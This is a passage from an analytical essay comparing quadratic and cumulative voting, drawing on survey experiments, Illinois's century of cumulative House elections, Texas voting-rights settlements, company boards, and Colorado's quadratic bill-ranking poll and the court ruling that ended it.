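The same people had spread their points much more evenly. Anyone who put all 100 points on one proposition would be among the 24% for whom red was the best choice, so at least three-quarters of the group must have divided their points. They could move points between propositions one for one, as on a cumulative ballot. But the points only described how important each issue was and did not affect the outcome of any vote. People may well divide a linear budget when a researcher asks about their priorities, yet put all of it on one proposition when they are trying to win.

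The storable ballot gave people only one bonus vote, so it could not reveal plumping, but it does show how they chose where to put that vote. About 74% put it on the proposition to which they had given the most points. Casella and Sanchez estimate that 63% of participants deliberately chose their top priority, 23% chose at random, 9% chose a familiar education issue and 4% chose the closest contest. In the theory, voters weigh the closeness of a contest as heavily as its value to them. These participants had little information about closeness when they first chose, but very few changed their answers when the researchers showed them a poll at the end.

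The most direct support for the prediction about linear pricing is second-hand. *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) cites Louviere and Islam (2008) as showing that a linear budget limits people to one or two key issues, while a quadratic budget allows more variety. Quarfoot and colleagues did not give anyone a linear budget.

Quarfoot and colleagues did observe how people spend 100 credits on ten policies at the exact quadratic price. About 59% of the answers were between two votes against and two votes in favour. The researchers had to group all answers from six to ten votes in favour to have enough for a stable estimate, so few people can have come close to plumping, which would have meant ten votes on one policy. The design may explain much of the contrast with the 40% who chose a red vote in California. On the coloured ballot, people chose between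 four packages, and every proposition in a package got the same weight. Quarfoot and colleagues let people adjust each policy separately, and the next vote always cost the fewest credits on a policy they had not yet voted on.

### Quadratic surveys and rating scales

Quarfoot and colleagues mainly wanted to compare quadratic voting with the Likert scale, a row of answers that here ran from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor". In February 2016 they surveyed members of a US market-research panel about ten policies, including background checks for gun buyers, a ban on abortion and a higher minimum wage. They randomly assigned people to one of three groups; 1,095 people completed the Likert version, 1,048 the quadratic version and 1,055 both, with the Likert questions first.

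A Likert scale lets people express strong feelings about every policy. Among respondents who completed both the Likert and quadratic versions of the survey, 13.1% gave the strongest possible Likert answer on at least eight of the ten policies, but only 7.2% cast three or more votes on that many in the quadratic version. One respondent gave strong Likert answers on every policy except sending troops to fight Islamic State. With a budget to divide among the policies, the same person voted only on the minimum wage, taxes on the wealthy and equal pay for women.

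Quarfoot and colleagues then asked people to tick any issues on which they wanted information about how to take action. People ticked 42.3% of the issues they supported most strongly on the Likert scale and 42.8% of those to which they gave at least three quadratic votes. In the quadratic group, however, interest rose with the number of votes. Researchers could therefore use the number of votes to tell which people with strong views were likely to want more information.

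That result is useful to a pollster, but ticking a box takes almost no effort, so it is weak evidence of a willingness to act. The result also doesn't show that the quadratic price was responsible, since a linear budget would also have forced people to choose between issues. Even without a budget, a researcher could follow each rating with a question about how important the issue is to the respondent, which would be a stronger comparison than a rating alone.

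A research group at the University of Illinois compared people's survey answers with the donations they said they would make. *I can show what I really like* (2021) reports two randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk, one on public opinion and the other on what matters to people when they watch a video. According to the group's own summary, Crowd Dynamics Lab's *In a nutshell* (2022), participants answered either a Likert survey or a quadratic one, then said how much of a possible $35 lottery prize they would donate to each cause or towards each aspect of the video. The quadratic answers matched the donations better than the Likert answers did, and medium and large budgets of credits worked better than small ones.

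Donating real winnings is a stronger test than ticking a box, but people chose their donations after completing the survey. Someone who had just divided a budget among several causes might divide the prize similarly out of habit or a wish to be consistent.

In a third experiment, the group tested one version of the survey with a budget but a linear price, and another with a quadratic price but no budget. In preliminary results, neither did significantly better than the Likert scale. Crowd Dynamics Lab concludes that a quadratic survey needs both the budget and the quadratic price to work.

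If it holds up, this is the best experimental evidence that quadratic pricing measures preferences better than linear pricing. But the group compared each version with the Likert scale, which can mislead. Suppose a quadratic survey beats the Likert scale by ten points and a linear one beats it by five, with a margin of error of eight points on every comparison. Only the quadratic survey's lead over the Likert scale would be statistically significant, but its five-point lead over the linear survey would not be. The summary doesn't give the figures needed to tell whether something like this happened.

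The result is also a little surprising, because donors face a linear price. Every dollar they give to one cause is a dollar less for another or for themselves, so one might expect a linear survey to predict their choices quite well.

### Point ballots in participatory budgeting

Researchers have tested linear ballots mostly against ticks and rankings, in studies of participatory budgeting. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) reports a Swiss laboratory study with 180 students from universities in Zurich, of whom only 16 had heard of participatory budgeting. Each read about 24 projects and then voted on them in six ways:

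- ticking as many projects as they liked
- ticking five
- ticking five and ranking them
- distributing five points
- distributing ten points
- distributing ten points over five projects

The researchers paid participants more if a larger share of the budget went to the projects they had selected. This gave participants some reason to vote strategically and perhaps to favour expensive projects, although such projects did not systematically get more votes.

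Participants found unlimited ticking the easiest method, but also the least expressive and the least suitable. Ranking five projects and distributing ten points among five projects both did significantly better on expressiveness and suitability. Ease of use had almost no effect on which methods participants thought suitable. Voters in an ordinary election may care more about ease than students in a laboratory, who have set aside the time and are paid for it.

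The point ballot that did well also limited how far voters could concentrate their points. The Swiss city of Aarau set a similar limit in its 2023 participatory budget, where voters had to distribute ten points among at least three projects, according to *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025). A voter using whole points could therefore give one project at most eight. Such a rule makes a cumulative ballot behave more like a quadratic one because voters cannot put all their points on one project. It also means that the votes of Aarau's 1,703 participants cannot show how many would have done so if allowed.

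Before the Aarau vote, Wellings and colleagues asked the students in their screen-layout survey to compare a cumulative ballot with one on which they ranked projects. The students rated how well they could express their preferences on each, from 0 to 10, and gave the cumulative ballot an average of 7.63 and the ranking 6.06. Three-quarters preferred the cumulative ballot. But when asked about voting methods in general, the same students leaned towards a simple, less accurate method over a complex, more accurate one.

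The survey is weak evidence. Only 27 of the 90 students the researchers contacted replied, and 75% of 27 is not a whole number, so it is unclear how many answered that question. Wellings and colleagues call the difference in expressiveness significant at the 95% level, which normally requires a p-value below 0.05, but they report 0.15. This means a difference at least this large would turn up about 15% of the time by chance alone.

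Cumulative ballots may also change who votes. Wellings and colleagues cite an experiment by Casella, Guo and Jiang (2023) for the claim that cumulative voting can raise a minority's turnout relative to the majority's, as well as its share of seats. Higher relative turnout would add to the advantage a minority already gets by concentrating its votes. Experiments that give every participant a ballot cannot detect the effect on turnout, because people who would stay home in a real election vote anyway.

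Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, ran a much larger experiment, with 1,800 participants and four simulated budgets. They tested six formats, including ticking five projects, attaching numbers to projects and ranking them. Ticking five projects gave the best user experience, though not by a large margin, according to *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023), a survey of the field. The formats took people similar amounts of time, except for ranking projects by value for money, which took significantly longer. Putting a number on each project is therefore not much slower than ticking projects, at least on a screen.

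Fairstein and colleagues also found that the winners depended heavily on the ballot format and on how many people took part when votes were counted under the "greedy" rule. Many cities use this rule, which funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. The winners changed little under the method of equal shares, which Aarau used and which gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support. A city that uses equal shares may therefore have less at stake in choosing a ballot format, though Fairstein and colleagues did not include a quadratic ballot.

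### Time, effort and mistakes

Quarfoot and colleagues found that people spent an average of 132 seconds voting on the ten policies with quadratic votes and 102 seconds with the Likert scale. The quadratic group also had a 90-second introductory video. In the group that completed both versions, the quadratic part took only 14 seconds longer than the Likert part, probably because people had already thought about the policies. The extra effort did not drive many people away, as 65% completed the quadratic version and 68% completed the Likert version.

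Respondents were slightly less happy with the quadratic survey, rating it 7.9 out of 10 against 8.5. Some who disliked it said the budget kept them from expressing how they really felt. A linear budget would probably draw some of the same complaints, since it also stops people from giving full support to everything.

Quadratic voters changed their answers about five times on average, compared with once for people using the Likert scale. They revised their votes on 35% of the policies they voted on, compared with 8% for the Likert group. Quarfoot and colleagues interpret this as a sign of greater thought, and respondents' comments partly support this. But 3.5 of the five changes made a vote stronger, and people may have made some of these only to use up spare credits. The count also includes cases where someone paused for two seconds and then added another vote on the same policy.

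Spare credits can distort the results as well. Fewer people than expected left a policy at zero votes, and Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that some bought a vote on a policy they were neutral about just to use up their credits. For example, someone who casts seven, five and five votes spends 99 credits, and the last credit can buy only a vote on a policy they have ignored. This is less of a problem under linear pricing, where the last credit can buy another vote for their favourite.

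Revising a quadratic ballot is also harder. On a cumulative ballot, taking a vote from one project frees one vote for another. On a quadratic ballot, going from six votes to five frees 11 credits, which is enough for three votes on an untouched option or a fifth vote on an option that already has four, with 2 credits left over either way. *Organize, Then Vote* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) singles out these uneven trade-offs as one reason to expect quadratic surveys to be mentally demanding.

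A laboratory study tested whether a better screen layout would help people answer a quadratic survey. Its 41 participants voted on public spending, with either 6 or 24 options. Some used an ordinary list, while others sorted the options into positive, neutral and negative groups before voting. Those who sorted first spent more time on each option but moved around the list less, particularly when it was long. In interviews, they described thinking more about what they wanted and less about working the controls. People with either layout still found it demanding to form their preferences and manage the budget.

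The study had only about ten people for each combination of layout and length, so it is better suited to identifying difficulties than measuring them. Cheng and colleagues gave everyone a quadratic survey, so the results also don't show how much of the effort came from the square rule. Someone dividing a linear budget among 24 projects would still have to read all 24 and decide which matter most.

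There is little direct evidence on voters' mistakes. Casella and Sanchez excluded 18 of the 324 people assigned to storable votes and 10 of the 323 assigned to quadratic votes. These people had left the survey unfinished, failed an attention check or cast their bonus or red vote on a proposition on which they had abstained. These small numbers are no evidence that coloured votes confused people more than a bonus vote did. But people might have made more mistakes on an ordinary quadratic ballot, where they would have had to do the arithmetic themselves.

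### Deals between respondents

The California results show how little collusion it might take to change a close quadratic vote. The immigration proposition lost by 124.6 to 124.4. Suppose one supporter had cast a red vote, worth 2, for it, and another respondent had cast a red vote for bilingual education. If both had instead cast a yellow vote, worth 1.5, for each proposition, each would have received 3 votes from the pair instead of 2, and the immigration proposition would have won by 125.4 to 124.6.

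Two people with bonus votes could not have gained in this way, because swapping them would have left both totals the same.

Nobody in the survey could make either deal through the ballot itself, because people answered individually online and the researchers counted each special vote in the direction the respondent had already given for that proposition. Respondents also had little to gain, since the only payment that depended on the result went to a campaigning organisation. In the survey by Quarfoot and colleagues, no decision depended on the answers, so people had no reason to trade votes or to answer under a second name.

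## The record of cumulative voting in elections and companies

Illinois voters used cumulative ballots to elect their state House of Representatives for more than a century. Each district had three seats, and each voter had three votes. A voter could give one vote to each of three candidates, one and a half to each of two, or all three to one, which politicians called a "bullet". A party needed just over a quarter of a district's votes to guarantee one seat, just over half to guarantee two, and just over three-quarters to guarantee all three.

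### Seats for the second party in Illinois

The delegates who wrote Illinois's 1870 constitution wanted to ease a division left by the Civil War. In 1867, districts north of Springfield elected 52 Republicans and no Democrats, while districts to the south elected 24 Democrats and 8 Republicans (Sawyer and MacRae, 1962, *Game Theory and Cumulative Voting in Illinois*). In the first election with cumulative voting, all but one of the 51 districts elected members of both parties. Democrats won 34% of the northern seats, and the Republican share in the south rose from 25% to 38%.

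The House continued to match the parties' support closely. *The effects of the cutback*, a 1982 report by the state politics magazine Illinois Issues, compares each party's share of votes and seats from 1972 to 1980. The average gap was 0.8 percentage points in the House and 3 points in the state Senate, which had single-member districts. Much of the Senate's gap came from 1974, a bad year for Republicans.

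Smaller parties gained little from cumulative voting. In 1906 the Prohibition, Socialist and Labor parties together won 15% of the votes for the Illinois House but only three seats, less than 2% of the total, according to Illinois Issues' *History of cumulative voting, 1870-1970*. Each district had three seats, so a party with 5% or 10% of the votes could not expect to win one even if all its supporters gave all three of their votes to the same candidate.

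### Three candidates for three seats

Cumulative voting gave parties a reason to limit their nominations, since a party that ran too many candidates could spread its votes too thinly. In many districts the larger party nominated two people and the smaller party one, so all three were certain to win. Voters had no choice in 55% of the 510 House contests between 1916 and 1934, and still had none in nearly 45% of contests in the 1960s.

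Critics called this collusion. One way to test the charge is to ask what each party would have done if it had tried only to win as many seats as possible. The table assumes that each party's supporters divide their votes equally among its candidates, and it lists the larger party's seats first.

| Larger party's share of the votes | Larger party nominates | Smaller party nominates one | Smaller party nominates two |
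|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Two | 2–1 | 2–1 |
| 55% | Three | 2–1 | 1–2 |
| 65% | Two | 2–1 | 2–1 |
| 65% | Three | 2–1 | 3–0 |

With 55% of the votes, the larger party should nominate only two candidates, because it could lose a seat by nominating a third. The smaller party can safely nominate two, and it wins a second seat if the larger party nominates three. With 65%, the larger party can safely nominate three candidates and may win every seat, so the smaller party should nominate only one.

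Fear of splitting the vote therefore explains why one party in each district held back, but not why both did. Sawyer and MacRae found that the larger party rarely nominated three candidates, even where it would probably have won all three seats. They suggest that sitting members may have resisted extra nominations for fear of losing their own seats. Kenney, a political scientist and former delegate to the state's 1970 constitutional convention, similarly argued in *Cumulative Voting* (1976) that candidates in a real contest competed more with members of their own party than with the other side, because each wanted all three votes from the same supporters.

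Some of the restraint came from agreements between the parties. State representative Arthur Telcser, who defended cumulative voting, described "sweetheart deals" in which party leaders informally agreed to run two candidates from one party and one from the other. The Cato Institute describes such deals as common and adds that potential candidates faced pressure to stay off the ballot if they might split a party's vote.

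The state's Legislative Reference Bureau was more lenient in a pamphlet for the 1934 election. It argued that critics could not fairly blame the parties, because some limit on the number of candidates was "practically indispensable to the working of the system". This is a good defence of a party that limits its own list, but it does not justify two parties agreeing to leave voters without a choice.

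The deals probably changed the division of seats very little, since a contested election would usually have ended 2–1 as well. Voters lost the chance to choose which people held the seats, though they still had some choice in the primaries, which also used cumulative voting and offered more candidates than primaries in other states. But 94% of the House members who sought renomination between 1972 and 1980 won it.

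### How often the parties misjudged

Party committees had to decide on nominations before the vote, but they could forecast it reasonably well from the previous election. Sawyer and MacRae found a correlation of 0.82 between a party's votes in consecutive elections. Forecasts could still be wrong, and a party also had to get its supporters to divide their votes evenly among its candidates.

In the last cumulative election, the party with fewer votes won two of the three seats in four of 59 districts (Everson, *The bullet bites the dust*, 1981). This can happen when the larger party has one very popular candidate. If the larger party's two candidates get 30% and 21% of the votes and the smaller party's get 25% and 24%, the smaller party wins two seats with 49% of the votes.

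In all four districts the losing side had only 51% or 52% of the votes, and the errors cancelled out because each party gained two seats and lost two. This election therefore had no close parallel to the 60–40 reversal that is possible on a five-seat company board. The risk was smaller partly because the parties had become very cautious about nominations.

### A rule against short lists

Illinois's 1970 constitution kept cumulative voting but barred parties from limiting their nominations to fewer than two candidates in a district. According to Illinois Issues' *The 1970 Constitutional Convention*, Republicans at the convention had complained that the old system confused voters and let parties collude over candidates.

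The new rule worked well at first. Only two of the 177 House contests in 1972, 1974 and 1976 had three candidates for three seats. The parties then got around it by each nominating two people in the primary and having one nominee withdraw shortly before the general election. The number of uncontested districts rose to four in 1978 and seven in 1980, or eight by Everson's count.

Only 4% of House contests in the five elections from 1972 to 1980 gave voters no choice, compared with 7% in the Senate. An ordinary nomination rule had prevented most such contests in the House without changing the price of a vote.

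The contests were not always close. In 1980, Republican Bernard Epton won a House seat in Chicago with 6.8% of his district's votes. Nine members, all from the Chicago area, finished third in four-candidate races with 15% or less of the vote. A party's second nominee did little for voters where hardly anyone supported either of its candidates.

Linear pricing did make the two-to-one deals more attractive to the larger party, because even with 65% of the votes it could not take the third seat from a smaller party that put all its votes on one candidate. On a quadratic ballot with equal budgets, the larger party could win all three seats. If its supporters divided their credits equally among three candidates, each candidate would get 65/√3, or about 37.5 units, against 35 for the smaller party's only candidate. To make the deal, the larger party would then have to give up a seat it could win.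 But without a deal, the smaller party's voters, more than a third of the district, would have no representative from their party, which is what the delegates of 1870 were trying to prevent.

### Bribes and false names

Supporters of cumulative voting also hoped it would reduce vote buying. Joseph Medill, the newspaper owner who wrote the 1870 proposal, promised that it would remove temptations for "the corrupt use of money at elections". The main criticisms that Illinois Issues collected from later research concern uncontested seats, weak majorities and the power of party officials. They do not include bribery or false registration, which does not prove that elections were clean. The system's history therefore provides no measurement of how linear pricing affects either kind of fraud.

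Arithmetic suggests that the layout of districts would have mattered at least as much as the price. The table shows how many voters a briber must control to be certain of one seat in an area with 30,000 voters and three representatives, if the briber starts with no support and faces well-organised opponents.

| Election method | Voters needed for one seat |
|---|---|
| Three separate districts, one vote each | About 5,000 |
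| One district, cumulative ballot | About 7,500 |
| One district, quadratic ballot with equal budgets | About 11,000 |
| One district, block voting | About 15,000 |

The price rule changes the figures because it changes the share of voters needed to elect someone. A low threshold helps both honest minorities and bribers. The figures are the same for a briber who uses false registrations, if the 30,000 includes them. But under block voting, the 15,000 voters who secure one seat can also secure the other two.

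### Why Illinois gave it up

Illinois voted twice on cumulative voting within ten years. In December 1970, in a separate question alongside the new constitution, about 56% of voters chose to keep both it and the state's three-member districts. In November 1980, 68.8% voted for the "cutback amendment", which abolished both and reduced the House from 177 members to 118.

Complexity was part of the case for repeal. The League of Women Voters promised in a brochure that repeal would make voting procedures clearer by ending the use of three votes. Kenney had argued in 1976 that most voters did not understand the system, that some did not know it applied to primaries and that others thought it applied to other offices. Even Abner Mikva, a former member who wanted to bring the system back, conceded in 2001 that many people never quite understood how they could divide their votes. In *The case for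 cumulative voting*, he called this confusion the system's biggest drawback.

These are the impressions of politicians and campaigners, not measurements of voters' mistakes. Other motives affected the 1980 result. After the November 1978 election, legislators had raised their own pay by 40%, from $20,000 to $28,000, and the amendment gave voters a way to remove 59 of them. Illinois Issues' *The passage of the cutback amendment* concludes that the pay rise "was undoubtedly the fuse", and that the method of representation was a major issue for only a handful of people. Mikva also thought the repeal had little to do with cumulative voting. About 37% of those who went to the polls did not vote on the amendment.

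The 1970 vote is a somewhat better guide to what people thought of the ballot, because voters could not use it to shrink the House or punish anyone for a pay rise. But party leaders supported the existing system, and large majorities in Chicago outweighed opposition in most of the state's counties. Neither vote shows whether people found the ballot hard to use.

Campaigners for repeal had also promised more competition, but elections did not become more competitive. From 1984 to 1990, 97% of House members who stood for re-election won, compared with 95% in the last three cumulative elections. Everson, in *The Cutback at 10* (1991), found that repeal had almost eliminated moderate and liberal Republicans from Chicago and independent Democrats from the suburbs, and had helped party leaders control the House. Democrats also drew the new district boundaries, so Everson could not say how much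 of the change was due to the voting system.

### Local elections after voting-rights cases

By the time Illinois abandoned cumulative voting, minority groups elsewhere were using the federal Voting Rights Act to challenge block voting. A city could settle such a case by creating single-member districts or by keeping citywide elections and letting people put several votes on one candidate. Alamogordo, New Mexico, chose cumulative voting in a settlement in the late 1980s. By March 2012, more than fifty US communities, including Chilton County, Alabama, were using it as a result of voting-rights cases.

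Texas became the main testing ground for cumulative voting. In May 1995, 26 small cities and school districts there held cumulative elections, all because of litigation and most for the first time, according to the Texas Observer (1995). In ten of them, no minority candidate stood, according to FairVote's *Cumulative Voting at Work in Texas*, so the lower threshold for winning a seat could not help minority voters elect one.

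*Cumulative Voting and Latino Representation* (Brischetto and Engstrom, 1997) reports exit surveys from 15 places where Latino candidates ran against white candidates, with a sample that included 2,956 white and 624 Latino voters. The two groups tended to vote for different people, but Latino voters still elected candidates they supported. In an earlier article on the Texas surveys, *Cumulative voting as an alternative to districting*, Brischetto (1995) found that voters generally agreed the system was fair, but warned that it could not replace voter education and efforts to get people to the polls.

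The Amarillo school district in Texas, with about 161,000 residents, first used cumulative voting in May 2000. The League of United Latin American Citizens and three Hispanic plaintiffs had sued for single-member districts, and the two sides settled the case by agreeing to cumulative voting instead. Each voter had four votes for the four seats. They elected James Allen, the board's first black member, and Rita Sandoval, its first Hispanic woman.

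The results include some of the clearest field evidence that voters concentrate a linear budget. New Rules reports that 321 voters at a polling place in the largely black neighbourhood of North Heights gave Allen 744 votes. Each voter could give him at most four, so at least 141 of them, or 44%, must have given him more than one. Allen also had broad support, coming first in 11 of the city's 22 precincts and second in ten others, according to *Voting system lauded*, a local report on the election.

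The new ballot may not have changed who won. New Rules cites a close study of the results that found Allen and Sandoval would have won under the old rules too. That can only be an estimate, because people might have voted differently under the old rules and minority candidates might have been less willing to stand. *New voting system debuts* reports that Sandoval took the fourth seat with 14% of the votes. This was well below the 20% that would have guaranteed a seat, and it was enough only because other voters spread their votes over losing candidates.

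Turnout in 2000 was more than triple that of the previous election, though FairVote's *Cumulative voting was used to elect Amarillo's school board* attributes part of the rise to a separate measure on the same ballot. The drop in turnout at the next election suggests that the measure accounted for much of the rise. In 2000, Sandoval's 4,382 votes were 14% of the total, so about 7,800 people took part if everyone used all four votes. In 2002, voters had three votes each and the five candidates received 10,405 votes, which implies about 3,500 people on the same assumption. Citywide totals cannot show whether minority turnout rose relative to the majority's, as it did in the laboratory experiment by Casella, Guo and Jiang.

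Janie Rivas, a Latina candidate, won a seat in that second election with 2,458 votes, while the closest losing candidate received 1,975. FairVote's *Amarillo's Second Cumulative Voting Election a Success* (2002) reports that the board then had four white members, two Latino members and one black member.

Districts can also give minorities seats when their members live close together. After Illinois switched to single-member districts, the number of black House members stayed at 14 even though the House had shrunk by a third, so their share rose from about 8% to about 12%. Cumulative voting has a stronger advantage when a group is too spread out to be a majority in any possible district. FairVote's *Black Representation Under Cumulative Voting in IL* estimates that most black members of the Illinois House between 1954 and 1964 came from districts with white majorities.

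### Do voters understand the ballot?

Port Chester, a village in New York, provides better evidence than Illinois on whether voters understand cumulative voting. It first elected its trustees this way in June 2010, after a voting-rights case and an extensive campaign to teach people about the ballot. *Voter Competence with Cumulative Voting* reports an exit poll of 1,946 voters, more than half of those who voted. A large majority said they understood the system and had cast all their votes. Hispanic voters were particularly positive about the system.

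People may overestimate how well they understand a ballot, and the survey could not include anyone the new system had discouraged from voting. A voter may also know how to cast six votes without knowing when to give them all to one candidate. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that ordinary voters cannot manage a linear budget. It also suggests that organisers should plan to teach voters, which adds to the cost of an apparently simple system.

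Peoria, Illinois, elects half of its city council with a simpler form of cumulative voting. Voters mark the candidates they like, and their votes are divided equally among those candidates. Voters do not have to keep within a budget, but they cannot give one favourite more votes than another. FairVote's *Fair representation voting in Illinois* dates the system to 1991 and says it survived a vote in 2011. Peoria has since passed a measure in favour of ranked-choice voting, according to FairVote's *Illinois primary candidates win with under 30% of the vote*.

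Some places have kept cumulative voting for decades. Efrati's *Local Elections in Texas Demonstrate the Power* counted more than 50 Texas jurisdictions, including Amarillo, that used cumulative voting on a single day. Alamogordo, where the modern revival began, was electing at least one city commissioner from a single-seat district by November 2025. With one seat and equal budgets, a cumulative ballot works the same way as an ordinary one. Alamogordo Town News' *Stephen Burnett Secures Reelection in Alamogordo's District 2* reports that the winner received 433 votes to his opponent's 317.

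### Company boards

Companies apply linear pricing to shares rather than to people, so a shareholder gains nothing by dividing a holding among several accounts. Investors who want more votes must buy more shares or persuade other shareholders to join them.

The number of seats matters as much as the number of shares. In an election for nine directors, a shareholder with 22% of the votes is certain of two seats, since the threshold for two is 20%. Managers can weaken this guarantee without changing the price of a vote by staggering the board. If shareholders elect only three of the nine directors each year, the threshold for a single seat rises to 25%, and the same shareholder is no longer certain of electing anyone in any year. Cutting the board to three members would raise the threshold to the same level.

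The share of votes that guaranteed a seat on an English school board varied widely under the same cumulative voting rule, because the boards differed in size. Sawyer and MacRae note that they had between five and fifteen members. A group needed just over a sixth of the votes to guarantee a seat on the smallest boards, but only just over a sixteenth on the largest.

Investors seem to have put some value on cumulative voting. Bhagat and Brickley (1984), in *Cumulative Voting*, found that share prices fell on average when managers proposed to abolish it or reduce its effect. The fall is not a pure measure of what minority seats are worth, because investors may also take the proposal as a sign that managers are trying to protect themselves from a takeover.

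Opponents argue that cumulative voting divides boards and harms long-term profits. Governments differ on whether to require it. Seven US states have made it mandatory for companies, while others leave the choice to each company. China's governance code requires it at listed companies where one shareholder, together with any allies, holds at least 30% of the shares. In August 2025, South Korea's parliament voted to stop large listed companies from opting out.

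### Aarau's budget and the counting rule

Aarau's 2023 participatory budget combined a ten-point cumulative ballot with the method of equal shares. The counting method, rather than the ballot, allowed the city to fund more projects than it could have with the same money under the greedy rule.

Suppose 100 residents have 100,000 francs to spend, and every project costs 30,000. Sixty residents live in the north and give 4, 3 and 3 points to three northern projects. Forty live in the south and do the same for three southern projects.

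| Project | Points | Greedy rule | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| North 1 | 240 | Funded | Funded |
| North 2 | 180 | Funded | Funded |
| North 3 | 180 | Funded | Not funded |
| South 1 | 160 | Not funded | Funded |
| South 2 | 120 | Not funded | Not funded |
| South 3 | 120 | Not funded | Not funded |

The greedy rule spends as much as possible on the north. Under equal shares, each resident controls 1,000 francs, so the northern group can pay for two projects with its 60,000 francs, and the southern group can pay for one with its 40,000.

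Replacing the points with their square roots would not help the south. Its first project would get 80 votes, while the three northern projects would get about 120, 104 and 104. The greedy rule would again fund all three northern projects, so in this case the outcome depends on how votes are counted rather than how they are priced.

The southern residents could win a project under the greedy rule if they coordinated. Aarau's ballot allowed up to eight points for one project, so all forty could give eight to South 1 and one to each of the other two. South 1 would then lead with 320 points. Equal shares produces the same win from the original ballots, without coordination.

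## The record of quadratic voting and other square-root rules in use

Quadratic voting has a much shorter record than cumulative voting, and most quadratic votes have been advisory. How much a case reveals about manipulation depends partly on whether the organisers knew who was voting. The cases range from legislators ranking bills to online donors who can open as many accounts as they like.

### Ranking bills in Colorado

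Each spring, Colorado's legislature has far more bills than it can fund with the small sum left for new programmes. In 2019, more than 100 bills costing over $120 million in total were competing for $40 million, according to The Colorado Sun (2019). Chris Hansen, who chaired the House appropriations committee, asked the 41 Democrats in the 65-seat House to rank the bills on a quadratic ballot.

Hansen had tried a simpler ballot the year before, giving each House Democrat 15 votes for the 15 bills they most wanted to fund. It produced what he called "this big blob" of bills with roughly equal support. The quadratic ballot produced a clearer order, with a bill on equal pay for women in first place and health-care bills in five of the top ten places. Members cast some extra votes for their own bills but did not spend everything on them.

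Some major proposals got few votes, including one to legalise sports betting. Hansen thought his colleagues had realised that these would go ahead anyway and had saved their credits for bills in doubt. In theory, voters should do this, but it also means that the ranking did not measure how important members thought each bill was. Party leaders still funded some low-ranked bills, such as one to overhaul sales tax collection.

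Hansen said some House members had to remind themselves what a square was. Senate Democrats worried about glitches in the new software and ranked their favourite bills instead of using quadratic voting. Rachel Zenzinger, who ran the Senate process, later called ranking "more straightforward".

The House kept the quadratic ballot and the Senate later adopted it. The table draws on RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*, an account by the non-profit organisation that supplied the software, and on local news reports:

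| Year | Who used the quadratic ballot | Money for new bills |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | House Democrats | $40 million |
| 2021 | House and Senate Democrats | $50 million |
| 2022 | House and Senate Democrats, Senate Republicans | $40 million |
| 2023 | House and Senate Democrats | About $130 million |

State agencies also tried quadratic voting, after practising on a poll about favourite sports teams. A group working on behavioural health used it to compare 19 proposals and found strong support for creating a new state agency, which the governor then endorsed. In other cases the governor's office did not follow the results, which disappointed some participants.

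### Deals and lobbying among legislators

Legislators are well placed to trade votes because they know one another, have different priorities, and can return a favour the following year. Colorado Politics' *Colorado conservatives sue to block ‘quadratic voting’ by legislative Democrats* (2023) gives the budget of each Democratic legislator as 100 credits. Suppose ten of them each care only about their own bill. Acting alone, each can give it ten votes. If each instead casts three votes for each of the ten bills, using 90 credits, every bill gets 30 votes.

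The 2018 ballot was more open to such deals. The same ten members could have raised each bill's support from one vote to ten, and each member would still have had five votes left. Hansen's reform may therefore have reduced the gain from trading, although linear pricing would have removed it.

Nobody can tell from the ballots whether members made such deals, because they voted anonymously and RadicalxChange deleted the individual ballots after adding them up. Hansen argued that privacy protected members from pressure. "You couldn't go whisper in somebody's ear and have your preferences be stronger," he told The Colorado Sun. But a member who privately persuaded ten colleagues could still gain a good deal.

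Lobbyists tried to influence the ballot. State senator Kerry Donovan said they knew when the vote would take place and emailed members beforehand, according to KUNC's *A secret ballot system at Colorado’s statehouse is quietly killing bills* (2022). Her bill to spend $3 million a year on investigating wildfires passed the Senate unanimously but died in the House without a hearing. She blamed its low rank in the ballot. An email asking for support is ordinary lobbying, and her account does not show that anyone offered something in return.

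### What the Colorado court objected to

In 2023 a conservative group, the Public Trust Institute, and a resident, David Fornof, sued the legislature over the poll. Judge David Goldberg of Denver District Court ruled for them in January 2024 (*Order re*, 2024). He held that the poll counted as a meeting under the state's open-meetings law, even though members voted alone, and that it was an illegal secret ballot. He barred the legislators from using it "without full transparency".

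Goldberg called quadratic voting "a useful and legally acceptable practice" if it followed the open-meetings law. He wrote that a member's ranking could reveal "trading relationships" with other legislators, and that the public had a right to know about them. Publishing the ballots would help voters and journalists look for trades, but it would also let the traders check that their partners had kept their promises.

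In April 2024 the Democrats sent members a Google form that let each pick a limited number of bills in three categories, and published the answers by name. Goodland's *The votes are in and here’s what Colorado lawmakers want* describes the form as replacing the quadratic system. The Democrats could have kept the quadratic poll and run it openly. The new form was simpler but gave less detail. Among the more expensive bills, there was a five-way tie for first place in the Senate and a two-way tie in the House, according to KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024). Hansen had hoped in 2019 to solve the problem of ties at the top.

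The ruling concerns one state's law on how legislators conduct business, so it does not settle whether a US state could elect its officials by quadratic voting. Posner and Stephanopoulos had considered that question in 2016. Purchased credits face the greatest difficulty, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Harper v. Virginia Board of Elections* (1966) that states could not require people to pay a fee in order to vote. Issued credits avoid this objection because voters don't pay for them.

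Voters who spread their credits on a quadratic ballot cast more votes in all than those who concentrate them, so the ballot may not treat voters equally. The natural defence is that everyone has the same budget and the same choices. This problem doesn't arise with a cumulative ballot, because everyone gets the same total number of votes.

### A city council and a national competition

The metropolitan council in Nashville, Tennessee, used quadratic voting in 2022 to rank items for the city's budget. It released the results the same night (HPPR, *Colorado Democrats defend use of secret ballots at the Capitol*, 2023). Burkley Allen, who chaired the budget committee, said the council got a ranked list rather than "a bunch of things that got two votes each" (RadicalxChange, *Plural Voting in Nashville*). RadicalxChange promoted the ballot and is likely to quote favourable comments, but Allen's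 matches Hansen's complaint about the 15-vote ballot in Colorado.

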